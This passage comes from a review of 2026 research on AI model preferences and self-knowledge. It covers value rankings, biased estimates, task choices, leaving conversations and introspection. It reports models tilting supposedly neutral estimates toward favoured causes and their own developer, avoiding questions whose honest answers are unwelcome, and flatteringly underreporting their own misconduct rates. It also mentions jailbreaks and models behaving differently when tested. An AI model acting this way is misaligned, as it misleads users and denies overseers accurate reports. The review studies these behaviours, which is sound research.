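*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in 24 models. The researchers asked each model which of two values was more important, drawing the pairs from a list of 16 that included truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They then compared each model's ranking with the one implied by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. In some conditions, the models could also answer that the options were equal or that it depended.

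When the models had to both rank the values and choose in the dilemmas, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely. When they could decline to rank the values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation generally rose. In Llama 3.1 405B, it rose from about .2 to about .7. When they could decline in both tasks, it fell to around zero or below for many models.

The rise makes sense if the forced answers included many near-ties. Suppose a model clearly ranks truthfulness above creativity but has no preference between privacy and respect. Forcing it to choose between the second pair adds noise to its stated ranking, and a neutral option removes that noise.

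The fall may be weak evidence about the models' preferences. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, and between 48% and 100% of the models' answers about values were neutral. There are 120 pairs of 16 values, so if 90% of the answers are neutral, only 12 comparisons remain to rank all the values. A correlation based on so few comparisons would be low even if the model's non-neutral answers were consistent.

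A neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no preference. Most people would say that whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the situation, but they would be quite sure about a particular case. The dilemmas are closer to such cases. Mahajan and colleagues call the choices in them "revealed", but the model never faces the results, so in the terms used here they compared two kinds of stated preference.

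### Whether a high-ranked outcome motivates a model

If a model prefers one outcome to another, we might expect it to work harder for the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. They first had each model choose between outcomes in four domains: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and political policies. Utilities fitted to some of these choices predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of .944.

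Part of that accuracy comes from easy comparisons between saving more lives and saving fewer. In the three domains about saving lives, utilities rose almost perfectly with the number saved. For example, every model's three favourite outcomes about religion involved 1,000 people, and its three least favourite involved one. But accuracy was still .921 for policies, which have no such numbers.

Next, the models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that the task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They varied only whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other models then judged which of the two entries was better, without being told which outcome went with each entry. The table leaves out ties.

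| Comparison | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| High-ranked outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

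The models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked highly. They could have done better, since urging them to do so improved their work enough for the judges to notice. Larger gaps in utility between the outcomes made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The judges declared ties in more than half of the comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes, so they could have missed a slight effect, but it would have to be far smaller than the effect of encouragement.

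One explanation is that the rankings have no influence outside the choice task. Another is that developers train models to do every task well, whoever benefits. A good surgeon, similarly, takes equal care with all her patients even if she likes some more than others. The comparison is imperfect because harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the models' work. However, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so this effect may be a mild form of refusal rather than a response to the models' own rankings.

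Zhou and Ackerman infer that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. This inference is reasonable but limited, because preferences could affect a model's conduct in ways other than the quality of its work, and they didn't test the most capable models.

### Which behaviour does respond

Other behaviours do seem to follow preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman, a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusal patterns, while results for task performance were mixed or null.

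In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences affect their answers when the user wants an unbiased answer. In one test, they asked models for their most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs, they swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would send the money to the good cause half the time.

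Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58% of the time. In one case where an estimate below 40 million favored the good cause, Claude Opus 4.6 gradually lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million by revising its assumptions about the average giraffe.

The models may partly have been trying to please the user. When the estimate decided only whether the user or a friend would pick the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The bias was also among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and the friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so it is not limited to charitable causes.

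Claude models also favoured their own developer. They gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also leaned towards Anthropic in a second test, where the question was about the whole industry and the company appeared only as a tag in a tweet. In the first test, a model might reasonably have taken the question to be partly about the company named, but that explanation is less likely in the second.

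In these tests, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain. That is good evidence of a bias, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the bias by asking the model what it prefers. In another test, which does bear on this, they asked models how much they liked various human leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had rated higher, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

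Preferences therefore seem to affect which of several acceptable answers a model gives more than they affect how well it does a task. A plausible giraffe estimate takes no more work on one side of the threshold than on the other. This also fits the principle of compatibility from research on people, since picking an activity for a user is much closer to rating activities than writing a better essay is. Betley and colleagues report a possible exception from an exploratory experiment, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

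### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice between tasks at least has a consequence if the model must then carry out the task it chose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten developers this way. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then started the task.

In the first experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, like inventing joke meanings for acronyms. For the same amount of text, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

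Wang and colleagues call this tedium aversion. The comparison controls for length, so a general dislike of long answers doesn't explain it. A concern for accuracy might, because every extra Roman numeral is another chance to make a mistake, while a joke about an acronym can't be wrong in the same way. Models may also have learned from human writing that people avoid dull work, and choose as a person would.

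In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the question-and-answer site Quora. Models preferred explaining concepts to making ethical judgments or recommending products. Their favourites were questions that a language model had written to elicit the kind of essay models produce when they can write about anything. Wang and colleagues see this last preference as a taste for leisure, but the models may have favoured these questions because another model wrote them.

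Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on the scale used for chess ratings, which means it would be chosen only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question. Wang and colleagues describe this as covert sycophancy. But the models always had another question to answer instead, so the experiment doesn't show that they would evade or soften the truth if they were given only the unwelcome question.

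The models' preferences were quite similar. The median correlation between two models' rankings was .79 for types of question. In a third experiment, which used realistic work tasks, it was .53 for industries, and models tended to prefer professional and technical work to real estate and retail. A preference that every model shares can still be a disposition.

Some models had a strong position bias. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by a factor of 257 on the work tasks. Wang and colleagues removed this bias from their preference scores but not from their counts of cycles. More capable models had fewer cycles on the Quora questions (r = −.67), and the correlation weakened only to −.60 when Wang and colleagues excluded the most biased models. On the work tasks, the correlation was −.25 after the same exclusion and could be due to chance. Some of the apparent increase in coherence may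 therefore come from more capable models having less position bias.

### Whether doing the task costs a model anything

Economists trust revealed preferences because the chooser has something to lose. A person who agrees to sort 160 words gets bored and gives up time they could have spent on something else. It is unclear whether a model gives up anything, since it has no free time to lose and usually starts the next conversation without any memory of the last one.

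Wang and colleagues reply that the task itself gives the model a stake in its choice. That is true only if the model already cares which task it does, which is what the experiment is meant to test. They also define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which doesn't require anything to be at stake. Their results are good evidence of preferences in this sense. But under this definition, we need a reason to trust these choices more than stated preferences other than that the model has to face the consequences of its choice.

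Researchers could test this by offering models the same pairs of tasks with and without the requirement to do the chosen task, to see whether the requirement changes their choices. A change would still be hard to interpret, because a model told to "pick one task to complete" may consider which task it can do well, while one asked only for its opinion may consider which sounds more interesting.

Evidence from models' internal activity gives some reason to think their choices depend on more than the wording of the question. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) estimated utilities from the task choices of two open models and trained a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, to predict those utilities. The probe also worked on topics that weren't in its training data. Artificially strengthening or weakening the corresponding activity while the model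 was reading about a task had a large effect on which task it completed.

So an internal quantity helps cause the model's choices, which no questionnaire score can establish. But this quantity changed with the model's preferences when it played an evil character, and a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also predicted the choices of other characters. The model seems to use similar internal mechanisms to evaluate tasks whichever character it is playing, while its preferences depend partly on the character.

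### Costs inferred from medical decisions

A decision under uncertainty depends on the decision-maker's beliefs and preferences. A doctor who rarely diagnoses heart disease may think it is rare, or may be very reluctant to alarm healthy people. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated beliefs from preferences in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by asking models how likely a patient was to have a disease and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer the decision.

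Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model diagnoses the disease whenever its probability is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the two possible errors must be equally costly on average:

.20 × cost of missing the disease = .80 × cost of a false alarm

The model therefore acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad as a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues estimated such ratios for four kinds of diagnosis, allowing for some randomness in the decisions. They also asked the models to report their own ratios. This table shows how often the models' decisions matched the best decision under the estimated ratios and under the reported ones.

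| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The costs that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third of them. All the models tended to overstate how much worse they considered a missed disease than a false alarm.

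The inferred costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, and costs that match such a policy are easy to find. Still, two cost ratios can't fit just any set of hundreds of varied decisions, so the high percentages suggest the models were fairly consistent.

The models' preferences were less stable when the prompt changed. Adding a model's own probability estimate to the prompt gave the model no new evidence about the patient, but made it defer less and substantially changed the costs inferred from its decisions. A person who has settled how bad a missed diagnosis is shouldn't change her mind after hearing her own estimate repeated. The models were consistent within each version of the prompt, but their preferences didn't carry over from one version to the next.

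Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning came closest to the target most often, but even its cost ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases. Similarly, when Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of values as an instruction, the correlation between that ranking and the model's choices in the dilemmas rarely rose and often fell.

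### Leaving a conversation

Researchers can also let a model leave a conversation and record when it does. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, let models leave by using a tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering yes to a temporary message asking whether they wanted to leave. When three open models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, they left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

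The true rates are probably lower. Other chatbots wrote the earlier replies in these conversations, which for unclear reasons made the models more likely to leave, and some models said yes to the temporary message when they didn't seem to want to leave. After adjusting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%. The order of the options in the message also affected the answers.

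Models left conversations for some unsurprising reasons, such as abuse or harmful requests. But one model also tended to leave after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and models sometimes left when users insisted on playing the assistant.

Ensign and colleagues argue that leaving a conversation is not just another way of refusing a request, partly because a model's refusal rate didn't predict how often it left. In their tests, jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, generally made two small models refuse less often but leave more often. In up to 34% of cases, a model seemed willing both to comply with the request and to leave, compared with 0–2% without a jailbreak. If the models were willing to do either, their compliance would be a poor guide to what they would choose if they had an alternative.

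The 34% is uncertain, though, because a model that leaves at once gives no answer to classify as compliance or refusal. For the tool and the phrase, Ensign and colleagues therefore measured refusals in separate runs and multiplied the chance of leaving by the chance of not refusing. Suppose a model refuses a certain request half the time and would leave in exactly those cases. The calculation would put the rate of leaving without refusing at .50 × .50, or 25%, when the true rate is zero.

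## Whether a language model knows its own tendencies

A model's self-description can fail to match its behaviour either because the model has no stable tendency that a description could match, or because it has one and describes it wrongly. GPT-5's medical decisions suggest the second explanation. They fitted a fairly consistent trade-off between missed diseases and false alarms, but GPT-5 reported a different trade-off.

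### Priorities that models misreport

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) looked for misreported priorities in simpler choices. They asked four fairly small models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other on at least one attribute.

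From each model's choices between 400 pairs, they estimated a weight for every attribute:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of [weight × (A's level − B's level)]

Suppose the constant is zero and the weights are 1.5 for efficacy, 1.2 for safety and 0.4 for durability. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, two levels better on durability and one level worse on safety. The log-odds of choosing A are 1.5 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 1.1, so the model should choose A about 75% of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If the model chooses A and names durability as the main reason, it has probably misreported its priorities.

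The weights predicted 80.4% of choices between new pairs, but the attribute the model named matched the one with the largest contribution only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches are unavoidable. When the weights predict the wrong choice, the top attribute favours the option the model rejected, so a sensible reason for the actual choice can't match it. Excluding those cases, the match rate would be at most about 76%. Chance could produce many of these matches, because the chosen option often has only one or two advantages to name. If the levels were drawn evenly, naming one of those advantages at random would match at least about 60% of the time.

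A mismatch also means little when two attributes matter almost equally. Freedman and Toni therefore took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the attribute identified from the weights changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36.0%. In these cases, the model's past choices were usually a better guide to its priorities than its own account.

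### Self-knowledge or a good guess

A self-description can be correct without coming from self-knowledge. A woman who says she is more afraid of snakes than of rabbits is probably right, but a stranger could have said the same about her. A chatbot may likewise say that it rarely insults users because it has learned that chatbots rarely do. Its answers show self-knowledge only if they predict its behaviour better than a guess based on AI assistants in general would.

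*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied this standard to nine behavioural evaluations, covering demographic bias, exam accuracy, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct. It tested twelve model configurations, made up of six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these last three tested with reasoning on and off.

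They divided each evaluation into conditions and measured how often the model showed the behaviour in each. In the test of sycophancy, for example, each condition was an exam subject, and the rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer after the user insisted on a different one. They then asked the model to predict each rate and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A model that predicted 0% for every subject scored zero, because its predictions didn't show which subjects it was more likely to give in on.

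The researchers estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation to allow for noise in the measured rates, and excluded cases in which less than half of the variation in the rates was reliable. They chose the question wording using one set of conditions and scored the predictions on another. This table shows the average correlations.

| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
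|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | .04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | .16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | .19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | A different model | .28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | .24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | .28 |
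| The exact test items | Other models, about themselves | .35 |
| None | Other models' measured behaviour | .53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself rather than AI agents in general did not. With the exact items, the difference was −.03 (95% interval from −.10 to .03).

The figure of .35 makes the other models' answers look somewhat more accurate than they are individually, because averaging them cancels some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, which used one model's answers at a time, the answers correlated at .27 with that model's own behaviour and at .25 with the behaviour of other models, hardly a better match for its own.

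These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would then be nothing for a model to know about itself in particular. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation was specific to each model:

specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

If the correlation is .60 and the ceiling .90, the specific share is 1 − .44, or 56%. The estimates ranged from about 4% for exam accuracy, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, to about 97% for breaking an airline's rules while working as its customer service agent.

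On the airline tasks, models shown the items predicted their own behaviour better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The correlations were .11 against −.09 for breaking rules, and .22 against .02 for passing the customer to a human. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour just as well, at .24 and .21, which is hard to explain by self-knowledge. The comparison also covered only seven conditions, and the models saw only how each conversation began, so they had to forecast a long exchange.

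### The flattering shift

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. The flattering answer was also sometimes the more accurate one. One evaluation measured how often a model chose an exam answer it believed was wrong because that answer scored higher. Given only a description, models made predictions about themselves that were 2 points too low on average, while those about AI agents in general were 31 points too high.

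The two questions may invite different kinds of answer. When asked what it would do, a model often states a policy ("I would not"), whereas a question about AI agents in general sounds like a request for a frequency. In a separate comparison of wordings, 72% of models' answers about themselves were exactly zero, compared with 49% of their answers about AI agents. Many of these self-reports may therefore be closer to statements of intention than to forecasts.

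Models might also know their rates and hide them. Blandfort and Pawar tested this on the six smaller models with a list experiment, which gave the models a way to avoid confessing. The resulting predictions had a correlation of zero with behaviour (interval −.09 to .10), so the experiment didn't uncover hidden knowledge. They acknowledge, however, that they can't fully distinguish ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

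They also acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and that the most capable ones often never misbehaved, which left nothing to predict. The comparison by capability was also imprecise. On four evaluations, the self-reports of the three most capable models correlated with behaviour .02 more strongly than those of the smaller models, but the interval ran from −.12 to .17.

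### Predicting a single answer

Models seem to have some inside information about what they are about to say. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second letter of the animal they would add to a list, without writing the answer first. Initially the models did about as well as always guessing the most common result, so the researchers trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompt.

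They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting its own answers, with 49.4% accuracy compared with Llama's 36.6%. More training examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

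In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without telling it what had changed. Its predictions of its own behaviour then matched its new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7%. This makes it less likely that the model had just memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would say and then reads off the second letter. Similarly, a person asked which vegetable she would name can think "carrot" and report it without considering her general habits. On this explanation, the model has privileged access to one short answer, which a researcher could get more easily by asking for it.

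The advantage models had in predicting themselves disappeared in a task closer to a lasting tendency. Llama learned to predict with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer when the user pushed back, but GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. Models also failed to predict features of longer responses, such as whether a film review they wrote would be favourable.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training in 2026 with four other models and tested whether it also improved the models' reports of their tendencies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3 30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour across conditions rose only from .18 to .19, and Qwen's from .13 to .20. The ability to predict a single answer seems largely separate from the ability to report usual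 behaviour.

### Detecting a planted thought

The most direct evidence that models can report on their internal states comes from experiments that change those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked a model about a word such as "bread", recorded its internal activity, and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

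At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the added concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no added concept, it never claimed to detect one. It reported detecting a thought before mentioning the word, so it can't have worked out the answer by reading its own text. The added patterns didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that they made it more likely to say yes to any question.

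Most attempts still failed, and Lindsey had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested that it had noticed the concept in 2 of 50 trials. The model may also have invented its descriptions of how the thought felt, because Lindsey could check only whether there was a thought and what it was about.

Two studies have since reproduced the effect in models whose internal activity anyone can inspect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B could detect added patterns without false alarms, but only after it was trained to be an assistant. Before that training, it claimed to detect a pattern in about 40% of trials, whether or not one had been added. In another family of models, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model to prefer some answers to others.

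That training may also hide part of the ability. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that the probabilities models assigned to possible answers could reflect detection of an added concept, even though the answers they gave usually denied it. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no information about its internal state.

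The models may only notice that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* cites a study in which models couldn't reliably distinguish changes to their internal activity from matched changes to the text they were reading. Even if they do recognise what they are thinking at a given moment, that doesn't tell them whether they have a lasting tendency such as generosity.

### Describing a habit added by training

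Better evidence about lasting tendencies comes from giving a model a new habit and then asking the model about it. In 2025 Jan Betley and others reported that models could describe habits they had learned from examples, although nobody had trained them to describe those habits. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments with openly available models.

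In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2 9B to choose gambles over safer rewards. They then asked it, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and how willing it was to take risks on a scale from 0 to 100, much as the German panel asks people. All its answers counted as accurate descriptions of its new habit. A second model, trained to write insecure code, described its habit correctly in 85% of answers. A third learned to manipulate a user into saying a secret word while avoiding the word itself. It revealed the word correctly in 66% of answers when the word was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

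Unlike the animal prompts, these questions concern behaviour across many situations, but the model may answer them without examining its behaviour. Training it to choose gambles could make everything associated with risk more likely in its output, including the word "risk" when it describes itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed pattern to a model's internal activity reproduced most or all of the accurate self-descriptions. The patterns for risk-taking and insecure code were almost unrelated, and using one in the other's test gave accurate descriptions in only about 10–22% of answers. These results look more like separate changes, each affecting both a habit and its description, than a general ability to examine oneself.

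If the same training makes a model choose gambles and say that it likes risk, its answer is useful evidence of a disposition, whether or not we call that self-knowledge. We could learn more by asking the trained model how much risk other AI systems or people take. If it also described them as reckless, its answer about itself would be weaker evidence.

These habits are also unusually one-sided. A model trained only on risky choices has a simple tendency that one word can describe. Blandfort and Pawar's question was closer to asking an ordinary chatbot in which exam subjects it gives in to users most often, which is much harder to answer.

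### Training on past behaviour

If models lack a record of their own conduct, developers could try training them on one. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They showed each model several yes-or-no questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with yes. They then trained it to give the rate they had measured, such as 83.

A model's self-descriptions and its behaviour come from the same network, so training one can change the other. This makes it difficult to train a model to describe itself accurately. For example, a model that says yes 60% of the time might learn to report 60%, but the training might also make it say yes 75% of the time, so its report would be out of date. Researchers could measure the new rate and train the model again, but the rate might change again. They would need to reach a point where learning to describe the behaviour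 no longer changes it.

This problem is more serious in some models than in others. The researchers measured a form of acquiescence, which is how much more often a model endorsed a behaviour when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Training changed this difference by .27 on average in Llama 3.3 70B, but by only .05 in Gemma 4 31B. After training, Qwen 2.5 72B's predictions correlated at .95 with its old behaviour and .85 with its new behaviour, so they still partly described how it behaved before training. For Llama, whose behaviour had changed most, the correlations were .74 and .93, so its predictions mostly reflected its new behaviour.

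Training can also make a model's self-reports seem more accurate by making its behaviour more like that of other models. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by .41 after training, but the correlation between its behaviour and other models' also rose, by .12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of .29 that may reflect Gemma's knowledge of itself. The gains didn't extend consistently to the other evaluations.

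Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can be trained to report its next answer because that answer is already present in its internal activity, whereas how often it gives in across many conversations isn't represented in any particular place. They didn't test this hypothesis by looking inside the models, but it fits how people seem to judge themselves. Most of the Germans who rated their own appetite for risk thought back over things they had done. A chatbot with a log of its earlier conversations could probably describe its tendencies more accurately, but so could any other model that read the log.
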